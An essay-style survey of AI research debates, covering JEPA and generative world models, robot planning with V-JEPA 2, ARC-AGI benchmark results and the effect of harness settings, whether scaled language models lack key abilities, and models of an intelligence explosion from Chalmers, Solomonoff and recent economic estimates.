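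Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, used SIGReg to train a complete world model from raw images with a two-part loss:

loss = prediction error + 0.1 × SIGReg penalty

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics chip. In simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position, it planned up to 48 times faster than models built on large pretrained encoders and performed about as well overall. Maes and colleagues also adapted a test from infant psychology, based on the finding that babies tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The model's prediction error rose when a video broke the laws of physics.

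SIGReg prevents collapse, but probably not by producing the distribution that is ideal according to its theory. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that encodings trained this way do not form a Gaussian cloud. In such a cloud, a point's distance from the centre is unrelated to its direction, but the prediction part of the loss links distance to direction and so conflicts with SIGReg. Their alternative, PolarReg, controls distances and directions separately and allows them to be related. On a standard image collection, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

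### V-JEPA 2 on a real robot

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 in two stages. In the first, an encoder with up to 1 billion parameters learned from more than 1 million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden patches. This taught it how scenes change but not how a robot's actions affect them. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. The data did not include what task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded.

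The robot plans each move as follows:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The encoder turns this photograph and the current camera image into encodings.
2. The program picks 800 random moves of up to about 13 centimetres, and the predictor estimates the encoding that each would lead to.
3. The program keeps the moves whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal and picks 800 more that resemble them. It does ten rounds of this, which takes 16 seconds.
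4. The robot makes the resulting move, takes a new picture and plans again.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted to predict the results of robot actions. These are the success rates in the second laboratory, with ten attempts at each task:

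| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 10% | 0% |

This is impressive for so little robot data, but ten attempts is a small sample. V-JEPA 2 scored higher at moving a cup than at grasping one, although moving it includes grasping it. The comparison with Cosmos is also uneven, because Cosmos considered only 80 candidates per round. Even then, it needed four minutes per move, so an 18-move task would take 72 minutes, against about five for V-JEPA 2. The experiment is therefore better evidence that encodings reduce the computation needed for planning than that video generators model physics poorly.

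V-JEPA 2 often failed because it controlled the gripper slightly wrong, so that the gripper missed the rim of the cup or didn't open wide enough for the box. It was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. Most importantly, it could not plan a whole task. To move an object, it needed two extra photographs, one showing the object in the gripper and one showing it near its destination. Prediction errors build up over longer sequences, and planning further ahead runs into the same combinatorial explosion that limits symbolic reasoning programs.

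The same encoder did well at predicting human behaviour over short periods. Given a video of someone cooking, it had to identify the action that would begin one second later. Its top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 28% for the best earlier system. It was less accurate when predicting further ahead.

### Dreamer, Genie and other generative models

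*Generative* world models learn to produce observations, such as images, as well as or instead of encodings. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, is generative, but like JEPA it compresses images into encodings and predicts how they will change. It differs in that, during training, another network learns to rebuild the image from the encoding. Dreamer then practises by reinforcement learning on predicted sequences of encodings, without generating images.

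DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human play. Collecting them takes many steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, but the program received a reward at each of twelve milestones. V-JEPA 2 had no rewards, so the two systems solved different problems.

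Google DeepMind's Genie creates virtual worlds that people and agents can explore. The first version, in 2024, learned from about 30,000 hours of video of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. It inferred eight kinds of action by finding codes that helped predict the next frame. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a three-dimensional scene that responds to the user at 24 frames a second and stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind has used such scenes to train and test agents, but a few minutes is short for most real tasks.

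More recent models are broader. World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, reports in *Atlas* (2026) that its model generates up to a minute of video with precise camera control and keeps improving with more computation. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs what a camera would see, so that people can compare the prediction with reality.

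A simple case supports LeCun's objection to reconstruction. In a video game with 84 × 84 pixels, a ball of four pixels makes up 0.06% of the picture. A model could leave it out with hardly any increase in reconstruction error, even though the ball decides the game. *From Generation to Simulation* adds some experimental support, reporting a study in which learning to predict, rather than to reconstruct, made a video model's encodings informative about actions. But Dreamer's results show that an agent can learn to act well with reconstruction. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), agrees with LeCun that pixel-perfect reconstruction should not be the goal, but values reconstruction for finding out what an encoding has lost. It concludes that only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters.

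### No agreed definition

Researchers often mean different things by "world model". *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow definition from reinforcement learning, in which one learned function predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and another predicts the reward. Many other researchers use the term for any general simulator that can be used to answer "what if" questions.

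Oh distinguishes *explicit* world models, which an agent can run forward step by step, from *implicit* ones, which are predictive patterns inside a network trained for something else. Whether language models have a world model depends partly on which kind counts. Fei-Fei Li instead sorts world models by what they produce: renderers generate images, simulators predict changes of state, and planners propose actions.

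The Shanghai team objects that Li's categories describe outputs but don't specify what the internal model should be. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power. This definition is broad enough to include both JEPA and Dreamer, but it excludes models of purely social or financial systems, which Zidan and colleagues include.

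The choice of definition affects how people interpret the evidence. By the narrow definition, V-JEPA 2 was not a world model after training on a million hours of video, because it could not yet take actions into account. Even after training on robot data, it had no reward predictor. A realistic video generator may also fail to meet the narrow definition, since the convincing future it shows might not be the one a particular action would cause.

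### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to pursue his approach at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. Fortune (2025) reported that AMI would be based in Paris, with LeCun as executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive. They hoped to raise €500 million.

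In March 2026, when the company was less than three months old, they raised considerably more, $1.03 billion, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The deal valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money. The company says its systems will predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan, with an emphasis on safety.

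LeCun claims that such systems are controllable because "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as quoted by VentureBeat. They do differ from a chatbot, which has no explicit goal that a user can inspect. But V-JEPA 2's planner only matches an encoding of the goal. If the encoding omits a glass beside the cup, nothing in the planner's objective penalizes knocking the glass over.

AMI had shown little in public by late 2026. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2, is now AMI's vice-president for world models. In September he described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has a partnership with Nabla and has explored uses in manufacturing and biomedicine.

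Most of the published evidence for LeCun's approach comes from elsewhere. Meta built V-JEPA 2, and researchers at universities and Samsung built LeWorldModel. Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed, in a study released on 29 October, that a small, well-trained model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times as large. Even if the result holds up, a better picture of the world is only part of what LeCun has promised. V-JEPA 2 already modeled the world well enough to move a cup, but people still had to break the task into steps.

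## Do scaled language models lack something essential?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In it, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. In January 2026, Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) described Yann LeCun's doubts about scaling as "more or less consensus".

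The respondents were not a random sample of researchers, and the question did not define "current approaches". In early 2025 the phrase could mean only pretraining on text, or it could also include RL and long reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced only months earlier. The leading models have since improved greatly through a combination of all three, so neither the doubters nor the minority have clearly been proved right.

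The doubts are easier to test as four separate claims: that LLMs cannot handle really new problems, need far too much data, stop learning once training ends, and do not understand the physical world. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, lists versions of all four among other problems and says LLMs have made no progress on any of them.

### Chollet's test of novelty

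François Chollet did the most to make the first claim testable. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the averaging over many tasks, his formula is roughly:

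intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

*Priors* are what the system knows at the start, and *experience* is what it then practises on. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test differs from both. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000. The first is more intelligent by this measure.

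Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one example (Willison (2024)), the rule is to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so people and machines should start with similar prior knowledge. Memorised answers are useless because every puzzle has a different rule.

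Chollet expected scaled-up pretraining to fail this test, and for years it did. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He also pointed out that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest test of its kind, so passing it meant only that a system had some ability to adapt.

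ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reported that GPT-4.5, one of the largest pretrained models of the time, scored 0% and o3 only 1–2%. The winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, reached 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The best entries proposed a solution, checked it against the examples and revised it repeatedly. By November 2026, the *Results* of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

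Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable as developers create training data that targets them.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player must work out what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, calls this the first major format change since 2019. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a program that tries everything does badly even if it eventually wins. At launch, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%.

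The scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its private reasoning after every action, and its oldest messages whenever the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. The score tripled when OpenAI kept the same model but preserved its reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it off.

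| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own harness) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hidden | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

Many reports of Astra's launch in September 2026 compared 99.9% with 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, so better memory helped it more on these games than longer thinking did.

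The November results include 100% for GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but these figures are not comparable with the 62.7% because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. Scores also vary widely between models. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A high score on fixed puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar environment, although the largest models now do both.

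ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation wrongly predicted AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its human baseline. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average.

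ARC Prize concludes that Astra has made meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules, no element of chance and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet reviewed this analysis before publication, so it probably reflects his current view. A year earlier, Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The two positions are consistent if the progress came from what developers added to pretraining. But the broader claim that systems built on language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems no longer looks tenable.

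Gary Marcus sees the same results as support for symbolic approaches to AI. Astra kept notes in its own compact code, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI model built explicit symbolic models of the games. He added that nobody knows how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

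LeCun has a stricter standard. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he thinks that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without any prior training, and that current LLMs therefore lack it. No person would meet this standard if it were taken literally, since an adult who plays an ARC game has decades of experience with objects, obstacles and goals. It is more useful to compare how much prior experience people and LLMs need to solve a new problem.

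### How much data does learning take?

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this the central weakness. He thinks the field has returned to an age of research, like the years from 2012 to 2020, when people tried many ideas. After 2020, companies could reliably improve their models by spending more on scaling. He believes this approach is now running short of data, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

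In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever offered a possible explanation for why models do so well on tests and then make strange mistakes in ordinary work. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find.

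Language models train on far more text than children encounter. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized collections of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepMind's Chinchilla, a modest model by today's standards, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many.

Defenders of LLMs reply that the comparison leaves out evolution, which gave children a brain already prepared for learning. They argue that pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, so the fair test is how quickly the trained model learns something new. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after reading a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Astra needed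 few actions on ARC-AGI-3, which is stronger evidence of such quick learning.

Sutskever has a good answer to the argument from evolution. Evolution could explain why people see and walk so well, but it had no time to prepare them for mathematics or programming, which they also learn from little data. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and he expects a machine with a comparable method in five to 20 years.

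ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle this, because its score counts only the actions a player takes in the game, while Chollet's formula also divides by the player's prior knowledge and practice. Astra trained on a vast amount of text and an unknown number of practice puzzles, so it may be more efficient than people by the test's measure and far less efficient by Chollet's. The test's measure is the relevant one for an employer who wants a model to learn a new job quickly, but Chollet's matters more in a field such as surgery, where a large body of training data may not exist.

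### Learning after training ends

Richard Sutton objects that language models stop learning from what they do once they are deployed. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, is much more positive about the models but shares part of this concern. He said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thinks they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

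Demis Hassabis, by contrast, told the audience at Google's 2026 developer conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and he believes AGI is possible within five years. He has also said that scaling will be at least a key component of AGI, although one or two breakthroughs may also be needed. He and Vinyals seem to agree that something is still missing, and Hassabis expects researchers to find it soon.

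Simply continuing to train a model during use does not work well, because learning a new skill changes weights that also store old ones. A network that trains only on legal documents for a month may get worse at programming. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* and have known about it since the late 1980s. Mixing old examples with the new ones helps, but it takes a lot of computation when the old examples are a large share of the internet.

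Most developers therefore leave the weights unchanged and give the model a better record of what has happened. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence for this approach, since retained reasoning and summaries nearly tripled the model's score with the same weights and a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%, not far above the model's 38.3%. A better memory would not have helped much if the model had been unable to learn during a game.

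A single game is short, however. An employee who reads and hears 20,000 words each working day takes in about 5 million words over a 250-day working year, several times what many current models can take in at once. A model in the same job would have to keep summarising, and each summary might drop a detail that matters later. People forget details too, but practice makes them faster and better at the work. Written notes may be a poor substitute for that learning, especially for skills that are hard to put into words.

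### Does predicting text produce a model of the world?

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table. If you push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explained anything so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, so this prediction failed. Their correct answers don't show whether the models had learned how objects behave or had picked up enough scattered hints to answer.

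In *Emergent World Representations*, posted in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a small language model they had trained on Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of each other's discs by trapping them at both ends. The training data consisted of 20 million random legal games, written only as lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", with no rules or mention of a board. The model learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

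Li and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network, a *probe*, to predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the first network was untrained.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe's output matched a different board, for example one with a black disc changed to white. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which should not have happened if the network did not use this internal board. Measured against those legal moves, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This is strong evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build an internal model of what produced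 them and use it.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can perform a task well without learning an accurate model of the world. The study trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time, even between places they had not seen paired in training. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that these directions implied, it contained many streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles.

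The faulty map caused failures when a journey left the usual route. A driver with a correct map would have found another way, but when Vafa and colleagues forced a detour at about 1% of turns, the share of journeys that one network completed fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random journeys handled detours much better than one trained on the shortest routes. They also found that an Othello network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Good players and efficient drivers cover only a small part of the possible positions and routes, and a network trained only on their games or journeys can predict well without learning the rest. The networks in both studies were tiny by current standards and each learned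 a single subject, so the results are weak evidence about how completely a large model represents the world.

### Laundry and dishes

The critics' case is now strongest on physical skill. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that in November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis tested nine leading models on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models practiced each task five times and could save instructions from those runs. Artificial Analysis then tested them with the rooms and lighting changed.

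All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, also played a toy piano and scored 71.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 46.1 for September's GPT-6 Astra. But no model put any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. The models were bad at grasping. Every time a robot got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

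These failures may have causes other than ignorance of physics. In a separate test with real robot arms, the group Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust its speed and to send several commands at once. With no change to the model, Astra went from standing three bottles upright in five of ten attempts to doing so in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. V-JEPA 2, which learned from video, was also weak at grasping, and nobody has yet shown that learning from video solves the problem that remains after learning from text.

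### Why it is hard to say what made the difference

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the Astra model of September 2026 to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. When ARC Prize let the model run code in one of its setups, Astra also wrote its own search algorithms and planners for each game. Supporters of scaling, reinforcement learning, symbolic methods and world models can therefore each point to something in Astra that they recommended.

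A failure is just as ambiguous. Transformer notes that some sceptics blame the structure of language models and others the way developers train them, and a low score alone does not distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI's harness experiment was informative because the model stayed the same while the memory settings changed. Similar comparisons could decide most of the dispute:

| Claim | Comparison | Result that would support the critics |
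|---|---|---|
| LLMs cannot handle novel problems | Train two otherwise identical models, one without any ARC-like practice, and test both on new kinds of game | The model without practice scores near zero |
| LLMs need too much data | Train an LLM and a rival design on the same child-sized collection of text and video | The rival learns new skills from far fewer examples |
| LLMs need lasting learning | Give two copies of a model the same job for a year; one keeps notes, and the other also updates its weights | The copy with notes levels off while the other keeps improving |
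| Text does not teach the physical world | Give a text-trained and a video-trained planner the same robot, controller and practice | The video-trained planner is much better at grasping and at unfamiliar objects |

Artificial Analysis's robot test already holds the body and the amount of practice constant, so adding a planner trained on video would be a fairly small step. The year-long job would require patience and a reliable way to update the model's weights. The novelty test is the hardest for outsiders to run, because only the developers know which puzzles their models were trained on.

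## Would AI that improves AI lead to superintelligence?

Even if today's language models lack something essential, they might help researchers find it. I. J. Good expected a much stronger effect. He thought that once machines can design better machines than people can, each generation could build a more intelligent successor. Whether this process would reach superintelligence depends mainly on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

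### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its best-known formal version. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
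2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

At each step, Chalmers assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Possible obstacles include a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build a successor. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument does not require a sudden take-off.

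He supports the first premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should eventually manage it too. The second premise requires a method that people can extend. A learning algorithm probably qualifies, because researchers can improve it and run it for longer, but brain emulation alone does not, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

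The third premise is the most important. It depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the newest system after 49 generations is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started, so there is no explosion even though each machine still designs a better one.

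Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. The example shows that talent matters, but not that its returns would stay high for dozens of generations of AI. Chalmers acknowledges that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, though he thinks a deliberate choice to stop is more likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

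He also notes that an ability that improves itself might not improve other abilities. A program could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at making peace. An explosion in programming ability would then matter less than the word "superintelligence" suggests, unless the program could also build other systems with the abilities it lacked.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

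If an AI system's capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, the growth is exponential, as with compound interest, and each doubling takes the same amount of time.

Now suppose that more capable systems also raise the percentage gain, because they do the research. If that percentage is itself proportional to *I*, capability grows at a rate proportional to *I* × *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*²

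With *I* = 1 at the start, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*). This is *hyperbolic* growth:

| Time *t* | Growth proportional to *I* | Growth proportional to *I*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 | unbounded |

Each doubling in the last column takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, which makes this a singularity in the mathematical sense.

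Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction underlies universal AI, was the first to apply such a model to AI progress, according to Genewein and colleagues. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with the observation that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the speed of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial. Let *c* be the size of that community, with the human community counting as 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial members. At *R* = 1, a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the initial price. His two assumptions combine into:

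d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

*A* is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when *c* is 1. The squared term makes *c* reach infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much delays this by only about 17 years, because the artificial researchers soon contribute far more than the original budget.

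Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He said that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community's capacity could grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. That prediction depends on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, and he admitted that expecting this from undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith based on past performance.

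### When feedback outruns diminishing returns

Solomonoff's model leaves out the tendency of discoveries to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Modern models include it. They usually concern a *software* intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the number of chips stays fixed. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort:

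growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*ˣ × *A*⁻ʸ

The exponent *x* measures how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *y* measures how quickly progress gets harder as the software improves.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *R* is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate varies as *A*ˣ⁻ʸ, so growth speeds up only if *x* is greater than *y*. With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%, and the growth rate is twice as high after ten doublings. If the two values are swapped, it is half as high after ten doublings. The equation d*I*/d*t* = *I*² is the extreme case in which *x* exceeds *y* by 1.

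Economists usually report the ratio *r* = *x*/*y*, so an explosion requires *r* to be above 1. They can estimate it from a period in which software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew. The extra effort must then have just offset the growing difficulty, which makes *r* the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates:

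| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Some of the past gains may also have come from growing computing power for experiments. If so, comparing those gains with staff numbers alone makes *r* look too high.

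Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out what the higher values of *r* would mean. The group includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it.

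The need to test new algorithms might well hinder a software explosion. Chan and colleagues say that one appears impossible if the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They find the evidence on this mixed, because researchers can learn some things from small experiments. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however quickly an AI designs it.

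Tadepalli adds the condition that AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, as well as doing its existing tasks more efficiently. Representing research effort as a single number hides this condition. If people have to do one month of the work in a ten-month project, even infinitely fast AI could not shorten the project to less than one month. Wider abilities are not enough by themselves either, because a fixed number of chips then has to cover more tasks.

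He ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for identifying what to measure. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

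Before language models became widely used, most machine-learning researchers were unconvinced by a similar claim. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of people who had published at two leading conferences. One question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct. There was little data on AI doing research at the time, and many respondents had probably never studied the argument closely.

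### One runaway system or many contributors?

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an intelligence explosion would benefit one project or the whole economy.

Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks. He argued that small changes to a mind can have enormous effects, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' and have a similar overall design, yet humans have reached the Moon. An AI that rewrote its own thinking would also be changing the process that produces its improvements. That had never happened before, because evolution never redesigned natural selection and human inventors cannot redesign their brains.

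Hanson replied with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its other tools until it can take over the world economy. Sensible investors would turn it down, because no company makes more than a small share of the tools it needs, and good ideas leak to competitors. He thought intelligence was similar because it consists of many skills and pieces of knowledge, which different groups develop and trade. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no group kept the benefits to itself.

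Yudkowsky answered that ordinary tools leave the most important part, the human brain, unchanged. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that better tools would help people build still better ones. Engelbart's tools spread widely but didn't set off an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky attributed to their users' brains staying the same. Hanson could take the same history as evidence that self-improving tools rarely give their inventors control.

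Progress so far has looked more like Hanson's account. It has required enormous amounts of computing and data, and many small improvements by different groups. Several companies have models of similar ability, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best private ones. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that does most of its own research, which no company has yet built.

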